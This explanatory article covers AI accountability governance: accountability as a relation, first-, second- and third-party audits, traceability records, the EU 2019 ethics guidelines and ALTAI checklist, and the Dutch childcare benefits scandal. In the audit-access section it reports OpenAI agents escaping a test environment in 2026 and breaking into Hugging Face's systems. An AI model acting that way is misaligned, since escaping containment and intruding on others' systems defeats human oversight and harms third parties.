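# Governance Frameworks for AI Accountability: Traceability, Reporting and Audit Before and During Deployment

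## What accountability, traceability and audit mean

AI accountability is the set of arrangements that make organisations answer for what their AI systems do to people. An organisation may be a provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or a deployer, which uses the system in its own work. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. Interest in accountability grew as companies and governments began to use statistical models in decisions about credit, jobs, housing and welfare, and the people affected found that they could not get an explanation. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a supplier and counted as protected intellectual property.

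### Accountability as a relation

People often call an organisation "accountable" as a compliment, meaning roughly that it behaves openly and fairly. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which somebody can call an actor to account. An outsider can check whether the mechanism exists, but whether an organisation has the virtue is a matter of opinion.

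*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines the mechanism of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The article is about the institutions of the European Union, but many researchers on algorithms have since borrowed its definition.

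The relation fails if any one part is missing. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. If the company only posts its test results on a website, it has been transparent, but no particular body has the task of questioning or judging them. If a regulator orders the software off the market without hearing the company, the regulator has exercised control, but nobody has explained anything. If an ethics board hears the developers and finds the software unfair, but cannot impose or trigger any consequences, the developers have only supplied information.

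Some scholars would count reporting and debate as enough for accountability, but Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from volunteering information. The forum need not impose consequences every time, and they can include vetoes and bad publicity as well as fines. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still hold people to account if parliament can act on the findings.

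AI can make it harder to identify the actor in an accountability relationship. Outsiders often cannot tell who in a large organisation contributed what to a decision, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Courts and regulators commonly avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation to account. But an AI system may involve several organisations, with one collecting the data, another training the model and a third using it. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish between the managers who decide to adopt a system, the developers who build it and the users who make decisions with it, because each can account for only part of the process.

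Accountability in Bovens's sense is also hard to apply before launch, because actors explain their conduct after the fact. A board that reviews a system at that stage can judge past conduct, such as the choice of data, but it cannot yet judge how the system treats people.

### Internal and external governance

Internal governance means the roles, committees, procedures and audits inside the organisation that builds or uses a system. External governance means checks by outside parties, such as regulators, independent auditors, courts and the public.

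Internal teams can read the code, question the engineers and have a design changed before it harms anyone, but they depend on the organisation for their jobs. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite Google, which dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its products. Internal teams also tend to focus on harms for which their employer could be liable. For example, a company that makes policing software focuses more on the police who buy it than on the people in the neighbourhoods they patrol.

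Outsiders have supplied many of the best-known findings. The US standards institute NIST regularly tested facial recognition software but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began doing so only after an outside audit called Gender Shades, and the software turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. But outsiders can examine only what they can access, and getting access can be risky. New York University researchers who studied how Facebook delivers advertisements received a cease-and-desist order.

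In practice the same records often serve both sides. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals who work with algorithmic systems. Of these, 74% said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 58% had sought outside guidance on what to keep. Another question found that 16% worked for organisations that had to record things they would rather not. The figures are a rough guide, because the respondents came from an online panel and most had five years' experience or less.

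### Who carries out the audit

An audit is a structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product, so the auditor has the most access and the least independence. In a second-party audit, the examiner is the other party to a contract or someone that party hires. For example, a city might test facial recognition software for bias before paying for it. The buyer can require access in the contract and refuse a bad product, but its interests may differ from those of the people being filmed. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both provider and deployer. Its conclusion is the most credible of the three if it had enough access, which depends on what the law or the company allows.

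Usage of audit terms varies, and the disagreement is nearly always over consultants paid by the developer. Some people call their work a third-party audit. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies it as second-party and warns of "audit washing" by firms that want to please their clients. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the hired firm an external auditor and reserve "third-party" for auditors the audited organisation did not hire. Readers therefore learn little from the label on a report unless they know who chose and paid the auditor.

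How auditors are paid matters a good deal, and the best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in which some plants' auditors were paid from a common pool instead of by the plant. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Measuring a plant's actual emissions can expose a lenient auditor, but an audit of a hiring model often has no comparably firm measure to check against. The temptation to be lenient is probably no weaker there, and false reports are harder to detect.

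Raji and colleagues conclude from this and similar evidence that a third-party audit can amount to a first-party one when the audited company picks and pays the auditor, decides the audit's scope and the auditor's access, and has little obligation to act on the result.

Independence is also of little use without access. In 2026 autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

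How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as the auditor, and varied how much of the model's internals each could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. More queries and computing power helped more than internal access when the auditor was estimating how differently a model treated two groups. But seeing the model's internal layers was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Both tests used small models that the researchers had trained themselves.

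Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to send a model queries and read its answers. They add that such testing cannot establish what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. An auditor needs records to establish these things.

### Traceability, auditability and their neighbours

A system is traceable if someone can reconstruct its data, design choices, versions, approvals and individual outputs from records. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) requires evidence of how people created the system and for what purpose, in addition to logs of what the machine did. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends traceability to how users behave with the system.

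Links between records are the weak point. A test report is worth little if nobody can show that the tested system is the one now running. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) reviewed the documentation of 47 platforms that companies use to release software or run AI models. An AI system's behaviour depends on its model version, instructions, available tools and settings, so Azarang looked for a digital fingerprint computed from all of these together. No platform recorded one by default. Of the 27 platforms built for serving models or running agents, 16 assigned version numbers, but a version number can stop matching the system it refers to. Azarang did not test the platforms, which may record more than their manuals mention. Still, in one real release, the field that should have identified the system was empty in all fourteen evidence records, and none of the pipeline's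 own checks detected the problem.

Auditability is the degree to which an auditor can examine a system and the organisation behind it. The 2019 European ethics guidelines treat it as part of accountability. It requires records, access and a standard to judge against. A bank with complete records is traceable, but it is hardly auditable if it shows them to no one or if nobody has defined unfair lending. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, find that many organisations lack the necessary records because developers who move quickly between projects regard documentation as optional.

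Neither property requires publication, since an auditor can work from confidential files. A company can also publish many documents and still leave out the important ones. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can make a system harder to understand.

Explaining a model's output is a separate task. Researchers have built many techniques that estimate which inputs pushed a model towards a given answer, but the fault may lie in the purpose someone chose for the model or in what a clerk typed. Cobbe and colleagues compare this with English administrative law, which imposes no general duty to give reasons. Courts mostly ask whether the process was proper. A judge could check whether an official relied on irrelevant information by looking at the variables the designers selected, the training data and the data entered for that decision, without understanding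 the model's inner workings.

### What each stage should leave behind

Chappidi and colleagues distinguish records about a system, such as design documents and risk assessments, from the logs it produces while it runs. Both accumulate over the system's life. The list below draws mainly on Cobbe and colleagues and on *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

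- Design: the system's purpose and the reasons for using a model at all, the origins of the data, the contracts with suppliers, the options that the team rejected, and an impact assessment, meaning a written analysis of whom the system may affect and how to limit the harm.
- Testing: the measures, the results, and the definition of fairness behind them. Definitions can conflict. Critics of one American tool for predicting reoffending looked at the defendants who committed no further crime, and showed that medium or high risk ratings had gone to black defendants in this group at over twice the rate for white ones. Its makers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice no tool can satisfy both tests, so somebody has to choose, and the choice belongs in the file.
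- Approval: who agreed to the launch, when, for which version and use, and on what evidence.
- Use: inputs, outputs, times, version numbers, and what any human involved did. These have to describe what really happened, since daily practice tends to depart from the manual.
- Change: what the team altered and why, the new test results, how much drift in the data or the model the organisation will tolerate, and what it did when monitoring found a problem.
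- Withdrawal: when and why the system stopped, and an archive that lasts as long as people can challenge its decisions. None of the twelve steps that Cobbe and colleagues set out covers this stage, although a refusal can outlive the model that produced it.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application in March. The bank retrains the model in June, and she complains in September. The bank wants to know whether the model worked as intended. The regulator wants to know whether the refusal was lawful and whether the bank checked the model for discrimination before using it. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, whether the bank had her details right, and how she can contest the result.

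| Record | Who needs it | Can the bank recreate it in September? |
|---|---|---|
| Her data exactly as the model received them | All three | No. Her credit file has changed since March |
| The March version of the model and its cut-off score | Bank, regulator | Not reliably. Retraining may produce a different model |
| Her score | All three | Yes, but only with both items above |
| The factors that weighed most against her | Applicant, bank | Yes, on the same condition |
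| What the loan officer saw, and whether the officer could overrule the model | All three | No, except from memory |
| Where the training data came from, and why the team chose these variables | Regulator, bank | The sources perhaps, the reasons hardly |
| Test results for different groups before launch | Regulator | The bank can run new tests, which do not prove what it knew at launch |
| Who approved the launch, and on what evidence | Regulator, bank | No |

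The explanation gets most of the attention in research, but it is among the easier things to produce later if the bank saved the inputs and the model. Without them, the bank can only explain how the June model would treat her today. Reasons and approvals are the hardest to recover because people change jobs, leaving the organisation with what Bovens calls "orphaned decisions".

The duty to record has to start before deployment, because the system is designed and approved before the first person applies, and the log must already be running when she does. At least 19% of the organisations surveyed by Chappidi and colleagues had added record-keeping to systems already in use, but a log added later doesn't cover what happened before it started. Such gaps are often unintentional. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people responsible don't think to record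 things.

Records can be false. One respondent told Chappidi and colleagues that staff had altered data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit. Engineers can address this in several ways, including logs that reveal any later edits. Recording everything is not a solution either, because a loan file holds intimate financial details that could leak or attract police interest. While the system is still being designed, someone at the bank has to decide what to keep, how long to keep it and who may open it.

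## The European ethics guidelines of 2019 and their checklist

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, voluntary recommendations for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. They recommend setting up internal and external governance frameworks so that somebody is accountable for the ethical side of decisions about AI. The guidelines include a checklist, which the group revised and published separately in 2020 as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*.

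### How the group worked

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, two months after adopting an AI strategy. Governments and other bodies had already produced many lists of ethical principles, and the Commission wanted guidance that developers could apply. Some of the public wanted this too. In the Commission's *European AI Alliance input for the first workshop of the AI HLEG*, one commenter wrote that everyone has an intuition of what "trust" means, but called for concrete indicators and suggested starting with human rights impact assessments.

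Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group that wrote the guidelines, describes the drafting in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group's 52 members came from universities, companies, trade unions, consumer organisations and other bodies. They had six months to write a draft and three more to finish it, while also preparing a second report with policy recommendations for governments. They had to work by consensus where they could. Any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did.

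The draft appeared on 18 December 2018 and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Some comments contradicted each other; for example, some readers found the tone too negative about AI and others found it too optimistic. Several readers wanted to know what to do when two ethical requirements conflict, so the group added a section on trade-offs.

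### From the draft to the final text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) recommended an "internal or external governance framework", which a company could have satisfied by appointing one of its own employees as ethics officer. The final text says "both internal and external", but its examples do not require both: a person in charge of AI ethics, or an internal or external ethics panel or board. It also suggests channels to industry or public oversight groups for reporting new ethical concerns. In both versions, the ethics officer or board oversees and advises but cannot replace legal oversight, such as that of a data protection officer. Neither version gives the board power to stop a project, so by Bovens's definition it is a forum only if somebody acts on its advice.

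Some companies combine the two kinds of governance. IMD's *How organizations navigate AI ethics* gives the example of SAP, a software company with an external advisory board on AI. It also warns that an ethics committee's decisions can clash with business priorities.

The draft's passage on accountability dealt almost entirely with remedies after harm. Money may be enough when a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, but an explanation and an apology may matter at least as much when a system discriminates. The final text keeps this idea, calls it redress, and adds three other parts of accountability that apply before anything goes wrong.

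The draft listed traceability and auditability as a single entry among technical methods that the group described as not mandatory. In the final text, traceability became part of the transparency requirement and auditability part of the accountability requirement. According to the draft, evaluation by auditors could help lay people accept the technology, whereas in the final version it can contribute to the technology's trustworthiness. The second is a better reason for auditing, since people can accept a bad system.

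### The seven requirements

The draft had ten requirements. The group merged several and added one on society and the environment, which left seven:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make their own choices and intervene
- technical robustness and safety, including accuracy, security and a fallback plan
- privacy and data governance
- transparency, made up of traceability, explainability and honest communication about what the system can do
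- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness, including access for disabled people
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The group placed traceability under transparency because it saw traceability mainly as a way to understand decisions. According to the draft, a record cannot always explain why a system reached a decision, but it can show how the decision came about, which helps people find an error and avoid repeating it. The final guidelines therefore call for documenting the data, how people gathered and labelled it, the algorithms, and the system's decisions. ALTAI describes traceability and auditability as fallback measures for when nobody can explain a model's output.

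The drawback of this arrangement is that a team could consider its transparency work finished once the records exist, because letting an auditor examine them falls under the accountability requirement.

### The four parts of accountability

The guidelines call for accountability mechanisms both before and after a system's development, deployment and use.

The first part, auditability, covers the algorithms, the data and the design process. Independent auditors should be able to examine applications that affect fundamental rights or are critical to safety. A system can meet this requirement without ever being audited. The guidelines do not set a timetable for audits, name an auditor or define what counts as a pass. They also protect business secrets, since auditability does not necessarily require information about business models and intellectual property to be openly available. The guidelines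 do not settle whether a company may also withhold this information from an auditor.

The second part is minimising and reporting negative impacts. An organisation should be able to report on the actions or decisions that led to an outcome, and to respond to the consequences. It should also identify, assess and document possible harm through impact assessments, carried out before and during a system's use and in proportion to the risk. The group's main reason is that this matters most to the people a system affects, directly or indirectly. They usually cannot see the choices that shaped the result. There is also a commercial reason, since the group expected people to use AI more readily if they could trust it.

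Reports may also come from employees or outsiders. The draft's checklist included only a question on whether third parties or employees could report risks and had a single contact point. The final text adds that whistle-blowers, NGOs, trade unions and others who raise legitimate concerns must have due protection. A voluntary guideline cannot protect anyone from dismissal, so that protection has to come from the employer or the law.

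The third part of the accountability section covers trade-offs. Suppose a developer can test whether a model treats ethnic groups equally only by collecting data on ethnicity, which intrudes on privacy. Under the guidelines, the organisation should identify the interests involved, weigh the risks to ethical principles and fundamental rights, and record the decision and the reasons for it. Whoever decides is accountable for how they made the decision and should keep reviewing it. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is the strictest sentence in the section, although the organisation applies it to itself.

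The fourth element of accountability is redress. People who suffer an unjust adverse impact should have an accessible way to obtain a remedy, and vulnerable groups should receive particular attention. The guidelines do not specify what form redress should take.

### Who does what inside the organisation

The guidelines also sketch how an organisation could divide the work of using the checklist:

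- Top management discusses and approves AI systems, deals with serious concerns that staff pass upwards, and consults affected workers and their representatives.
- The legal, compliance or corporate responsibility department monitors how staff use the checklist and updates internal policy.
- Product development applies the checklist to each product and logs the results for management.
- Quality assurance checks those results and escalates any that are unsatisfactory.
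- Human resources arranges training and recruits people with a suitable mix of skills and backgrounds.
- Procurement checks the AI products that the organisation buys.
- Developers and project managers use the checklist in their daily work and document the outcome.

A company that followed this plan would have a record of who assessed a system and who approved it, which is among the hardest information to recover later. But nearly everyone on the list works for the company and so depends on it.

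### The pilot and what changed after it

The group had meant to test its checklist on a few practical uses before finishing the guidelines. The draft promised versions for medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. There was no time for this, so, as Smuha recounts, the group instead proposed that the Commission run a pilot, which would also give the group longer to improve the list.

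The checklist's pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019, and over 350 stakeholders took part. They could fill in one of two online questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical people, or share their practices on the Commission's online forum. The group also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. The pilot could show whether people found the questions clear and useful, but not whether the checklist made any system safer, because nobody compared systems built with and without it.

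ALTAI followed in July 2020. It came with a glossary, an interactive online version and advice on who should fill it in, ideally a mixed team of developers, lawyers, managers, buyers and the staff who will use the system. The group also moved the fundamental rights impact assessment ahead of the checklist. The separate lists for different sectors were never published. ALTAI is one list for every sector, and organisations may use the parts they find relevant and add their own.

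The traceability questions in the 2018 and 2019 lists itemised what to document about building and testing a system: how the team programmed or trained it, and which data were used for training and testing. ALTAI's questions concentrate on the running system. They cover tracing the data and model behind a particular decision, logging decisions, and continuously checking the quality of inputs and outputs. The development process and the sourcing of training data now appear only in brackets, as examples of what makes a system auditable. The new version is better for investigating a single complaint, but gives a team less help in deciding what to document during design.

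The accountability part of the draft's checklist began with the question "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" Neither later list has this question under accountability. ALTAI has questions about external audits, a possible ethics review board, a way for outsiders to report problems, and redress, but a team can answer all of them without naming a responsible person.

### The checklist applied to a hospital

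Suppose a hospital buys a system that predicts which patients will miss their appointments. When the predicted risk is high, the system books a second patient into the same slot. If both turn up, one has to wait. The hospital answers ALTAI's questions on traceability and auditability truthfully.

| Question, in short | The hospital's answer | What the question catches or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Do you continuously assess the quality of input data? | Yes, a program flags missing entries | It catches gaps. It misses patients recorded as absent because their letter went to an old address |
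| Can you trace the data behind a decision? | Yes, for six months | It misses the patient who complains after eight, since the question sets no minimum period |
| Can you trace the model or rules behind a decision? | No, the supplier updates the model without notice | It catches a serious fault |
| Do you continuously assess the quality of outputs? | Yes, the scores stay within the expected range | It misses patients who wait for an hour, give up and go into the data as absent |
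| Do you log the system's decisions? | Yes | It misses the receptionist's changes, which are not the system's decisions |
| Have you set up mechanisms that make an audit easier? | Yes, the logs | It misses how poor the logs are |
| Can independent third parties audit the system? | Yes, the contract allows it | It misses the fact that nobody has arranged an audit |

The hospital answered yes to six of the seven questions. The "no" is useful because nobody could reconstruct a disputed booking without the model version, and the hospital can now demand version numbers from its supplier.

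The worst problem is that patients who work shifts or have no car miss more appointments, so the system double-books them more often and they wait longest. ALTAI's fairness section does cover this. It includes the question of whether the team assessed which groups the outcomes might affect disproportionately. A team that takes the question seriously would probably find the problem, but a team in a hurry could answer yes after a ten-minute discussion without finding it.

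### Ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group that wrote the guidelines, became their best-known critic. In April 2019 he accused the group of "ethics washing" in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He had worked on a list of "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, industry representatives pressed the group to remove the phrase, and the final text used "critical concerns" instead. He regarded trustworthy AI as a marketing story and argued that companies encourage ethical debate to delay regulation. He still considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

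The draft supports part of this account. It already uses the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", under which the group admits that its members could not agree on the content. About twenty of the listed members came from companies or business associations, including Google, IBM and Airbus. Two came from consumer organisations and one from a trade union confederation.

Smuha replies that adoption by consensus prevented any one camp from imposing its views, and that members often did not divide by background on the most controversial points. But Smuha's examples are general-purpose AI with human-level abilities and the principle of "doing good", not weapons or citizen scoring. Consensus stops industry from dictating the text, but it also gives industry, like everyone else, a good chance of blocking a prohibition.

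Smuha has a stronger answer to the charge that ethics served as a substitute for law. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to make law. After the consultation, the group set up a small legal task force, which separated legal duties from ethical ones in the text and stressed that the guidelines replace neither present nor future regulation. In June 2019 the group advised governments to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and checks before deployment for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The Commission credits both the guidelines and this advice with contributing to its approach to AI, and the EU AI Act later turned several of these ideas into binding duties. This makes it hard to argue that the guidelines prevented regulation, though they may have delayed it. The AI Act also does not show who removed the red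 lines.

The objection to self-assessment is harder to answer, because a company that fills in ALTAI chooses the questions, supplies the answers and decides whether they are good enough. In Gujarat, auditors reported false emissions figures when the plants they audited paid them, and ALTAI involves no auditor at all. The expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements. It presents the list as a way to encourage reflection, and had warned in the draft that trustworthy AI is not about ticking boxes.

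The list seems to cover suitable subjects for an aid to reflection. Bayerl et al. (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, worked with practitioners on six European uses of AI and arrived at twelve ethical principles, which broadly matched ALTAI. The emphasis varied by case, with auditability or the loss of human skills receiving particular attention in some. Agreement about the subjects does not show that the answers in a completed ALTAI are true, so a customer or regulator who receives one would still have to ask for the records behind it.

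## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded back money that many of them no longer had. The scandal, known in Dutch as the *toeslagenaffaire*, became public in 2018 and brought down the government in January 2021. From 2013 the authority used a statistical model to pick some of the claims it checked, and the model treated foreign citizenship as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority never assessed the model's effect on human rights before using it, and outsiders could find out almost nothing about the model.

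### The benefit and the hunt for fraud

The Dutch state refunds part of what working or studying parents pay for childcare, from a third for high earners up to 96% for low earners. The tax authority pays in advance, usually before it can check the claim, and calculates the final amount later. Parents have to return any surplus. Low earners receive the most, so they owe the most if the authority cancels the whole benefit.

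From 2011, political decisions pushed the authority to focus on fighting fraud. The pressure grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a small amount of cash. The authority also had to show that the money recovered through its new detection methods covered their cost. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive, because the authority gained from reclaiming a benefit whether or not the accusation was right.

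### How the model selected claims

Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report of July 2020 on how the tax authority used nationality. The selection worked as follows:

1. Staff trained the model on past applications that officials had found to be correct or incorrect.
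2. The training produced a scorecard, which gave points for each of several dozen indicators. They included the distance between home and nursery, the number of children, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
3. Each month the model scored all new applications and changes between 0 and 1. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher its score.
4. The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check. The authority normally approved low-scoring ones automatically.
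5. The official could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents.

An official who received a file could see the parent's details but not the indicators behind the score, and so could not tell whether the score resulted from an implausible distance or a foreign passport.

The model distinguished only between Dutch and non-Dutch, and counted people with a second nationality as Dutch. Foreign citizenship raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. Two applications that differed only in citizenship could still get different scores, so it is hard to accept the government's argument to Amnesty that this did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor.

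Nationality is relevant to the benefit because foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, but the model did not check for lawful residence. The regulator judged the model's nationality indicator discriminatory. It pointed out that an indicator covering residence permits and local registration would have been more informative about entitlement and relied less on nationality. The tax authority removed the nationality indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

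Officials also used nationality without the model. A team investigating organised fraud looked up the nationalities of people connected with a tip-off, in case people from one background were working together. In one case, suspicions about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led the authority to pull the records of all 6,074 Ghanaian citizens who had applied for childcare benefit.

### What followed for the families

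Officials could label a parent a fraudster for any mistake, however small. If a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or the parent had paid their own share of the costs late, the authority could stop the benefit and reclaim everything it had already paid. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

If a parent labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the authority also assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without looking into the case, and refused to let the parent pay in instalments. It used the threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

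*Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe over risks of using algorithms* reports that Chermaine Leysner, a social work student with three children under six, received a bill for over €100,000. She became depressed and burned out, separated from the children's father, and spent nine years dealing with the consequences. Other families lost their homes or jobs. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation.

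### Who could have stopped it

The tax authority's managers could have stopped the practice at any time, and had been told that something was wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the benefits department, wrote in a memo that the department had acted culpably in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors disregarded the advice. They had also been warned about data in 2012, when the regulator advised the government to stop recording the second nationalities of Dutch citizens. The national population register stopped recording them in January 2014, but the benefits department kept its old entries until June 2020.

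A data protection officer is an employee who independently monitors whether an organisation follows privacy law. The officer can advise but cannot halt a project, and is of little use to managers who don't ask. The clearest evidence is that the tax authority waited more than a year before asking its data protection officer about the risks of a separate list of suspected fraudsters. *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record-breaking GDPR fine* (2022), by the law firm Clifford Chance, describes the list as essentially a blacklist. It held 270,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022), and the regulator found six violations of privacy law, including the delay in consulting the officer.

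The regulator relied on outsiders to report the problem. According to the tax news service Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere complained after half its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefit. When the regulator asked about this in July 2017, the head of the tax authority replied that the authority held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select them for extra checks.

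Both statements were wrong or incomplete, and the benefits director corrected them only in April 2019, when inspectors visited the offices and examined the systems. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, complained in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) that the false answers had misled it and delayed its work. It had the power to visit, however, and did so only 21 months after the false answer. The decision fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021, ten months after the government had fallen.

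The National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, reported as early as August 2017 on the cases of 232 families and found the authority's approach disproportionately harsh. But an ombudsman cannot order anyone to repay money, and little changed. In February 2018 the Ombudsman also began investigating the risk profiles, but dropped that inquiry in December.

Parents could also go to court. For years the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held that a parent who had not paid the full personal contribution was not entitled to any benefit. Judges could have helped these parents but believed that the law forbade it. The Council abandoned its interpretation in October 2019.

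Parliament had passed the strict law and pressed for action against fraud. Its members could not get meaningful information about the model. In July 2020, Parliament appointed a committee of inquiry. The committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, appeared that December and blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned a month later. In Bovens's terms, this was accountability with consequences, but it came after most of the damage to the families had been done.

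### Would better records have prevented the harm?

Poor records hampered the investigation. The tax authority had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the use of nationality only from that date, although the authority said this use began in 2013. It is also unclear how often staff counted applicants by nationality. A July 2013 order required a monthly overview. The employee responsible had deleted the queries, citing privacy law, but one result survived in a colleague's own files.

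Some important records did exist, though. The scorecards from March 2016 onwards listed citizenship as an indicator, which contradicted what the tax authority told the regulator in July 2017. Palmen's memo was also in the files. More paperwork would not have given the regulator access to the scorecards or made managers act on the memo.

At 100 applications a month, the model would also have sent officials at most 8,400 between the start of 2013 and the end of 2019, and some of these would have been correct or come from a parent it had already selected. By mid-2021, 19,000 parents had already received compensation, more than double that number. This comparison assumes that the monthly figure held throughout, which can't be checked because records are missing. But the tax authority also said that it did not use the model to choose its group fraud cases, and Amnesty itself calls the model a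 "small but important" part of the scandal.

Leysner's bill arrived in 2012, a year before the model came into use. People had read the law as requiring full repayment even for a small mistake, and the €3,000 threshold was a shortcut that anyone could understand. A court that considered full repayment compulsory would have ordered it even with a perfect log of the model's scores.

Better traceability would probably have helped in two ways. If the authority had written down before 2013 why it wanted citizenship as an indicator, a lawyer or outside reviewer could have objected before any family was scored. Canada now requires an impact assessment for automated government decisions, which is meant to prompt such questions. And if officials had recorded what was wrong with each claim and told the parents, some could have supplied a missing signature. These records would have exposed the discrimination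 earlier and spared some families, but most of the debts came from the rules and how officials applied them.

### The audit of nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits government spending and policy for parliament, began examining algorithms while the scandal was unfolding. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that ministers needed to scrutinise complex algorithms more closely. The government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in consultation with government organisations. The requirements cover governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as access rights, and include ethical considerations throughout.

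The Court then applied the requirements to nine algorithms at nine organisations. Some were simple aids, such as one that helps send traffic fines to the right address, while others made partly automated decisions, such as those on housing benefit. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), three passed. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

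The police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where crime is likely. The office that issues identity data and the migration directorate had outsourced the development of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. As a result, the identity office could not verify for itself whether its software assessed passport photographs correctly. An auditor can find ordinary management failures like these in the files and contracts.

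*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains that the Court chose its cases through a risk analysis, so six failures out of nine do not mean that two-thirds of government algorithms are defective. The Court also found that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

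Two years later, many agencies still did not know the risks of their own systems. In October 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the central government was using or had tested, and about half lacked a proper risk assessment, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes the same kind of discrimination in an algorithm that the student finance agency used to look for fraud.

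### The algorithm register

The government opened a public Algorithm Register in 2022, partly at parliament's request. An entry describes what an algorithm does and states whether it is in use and which impact assessment the agency made. One entry explains how the health inspectorate uses a decision tree to decide which new care providers to look at first. If the childcare model had been listed, a parent or journalist who found the entry would at least have known that the model existed and could have asked about its indicators. But agencies write their own entries, so the register depends on the honesty of the agencies it is meant to hold accountable.

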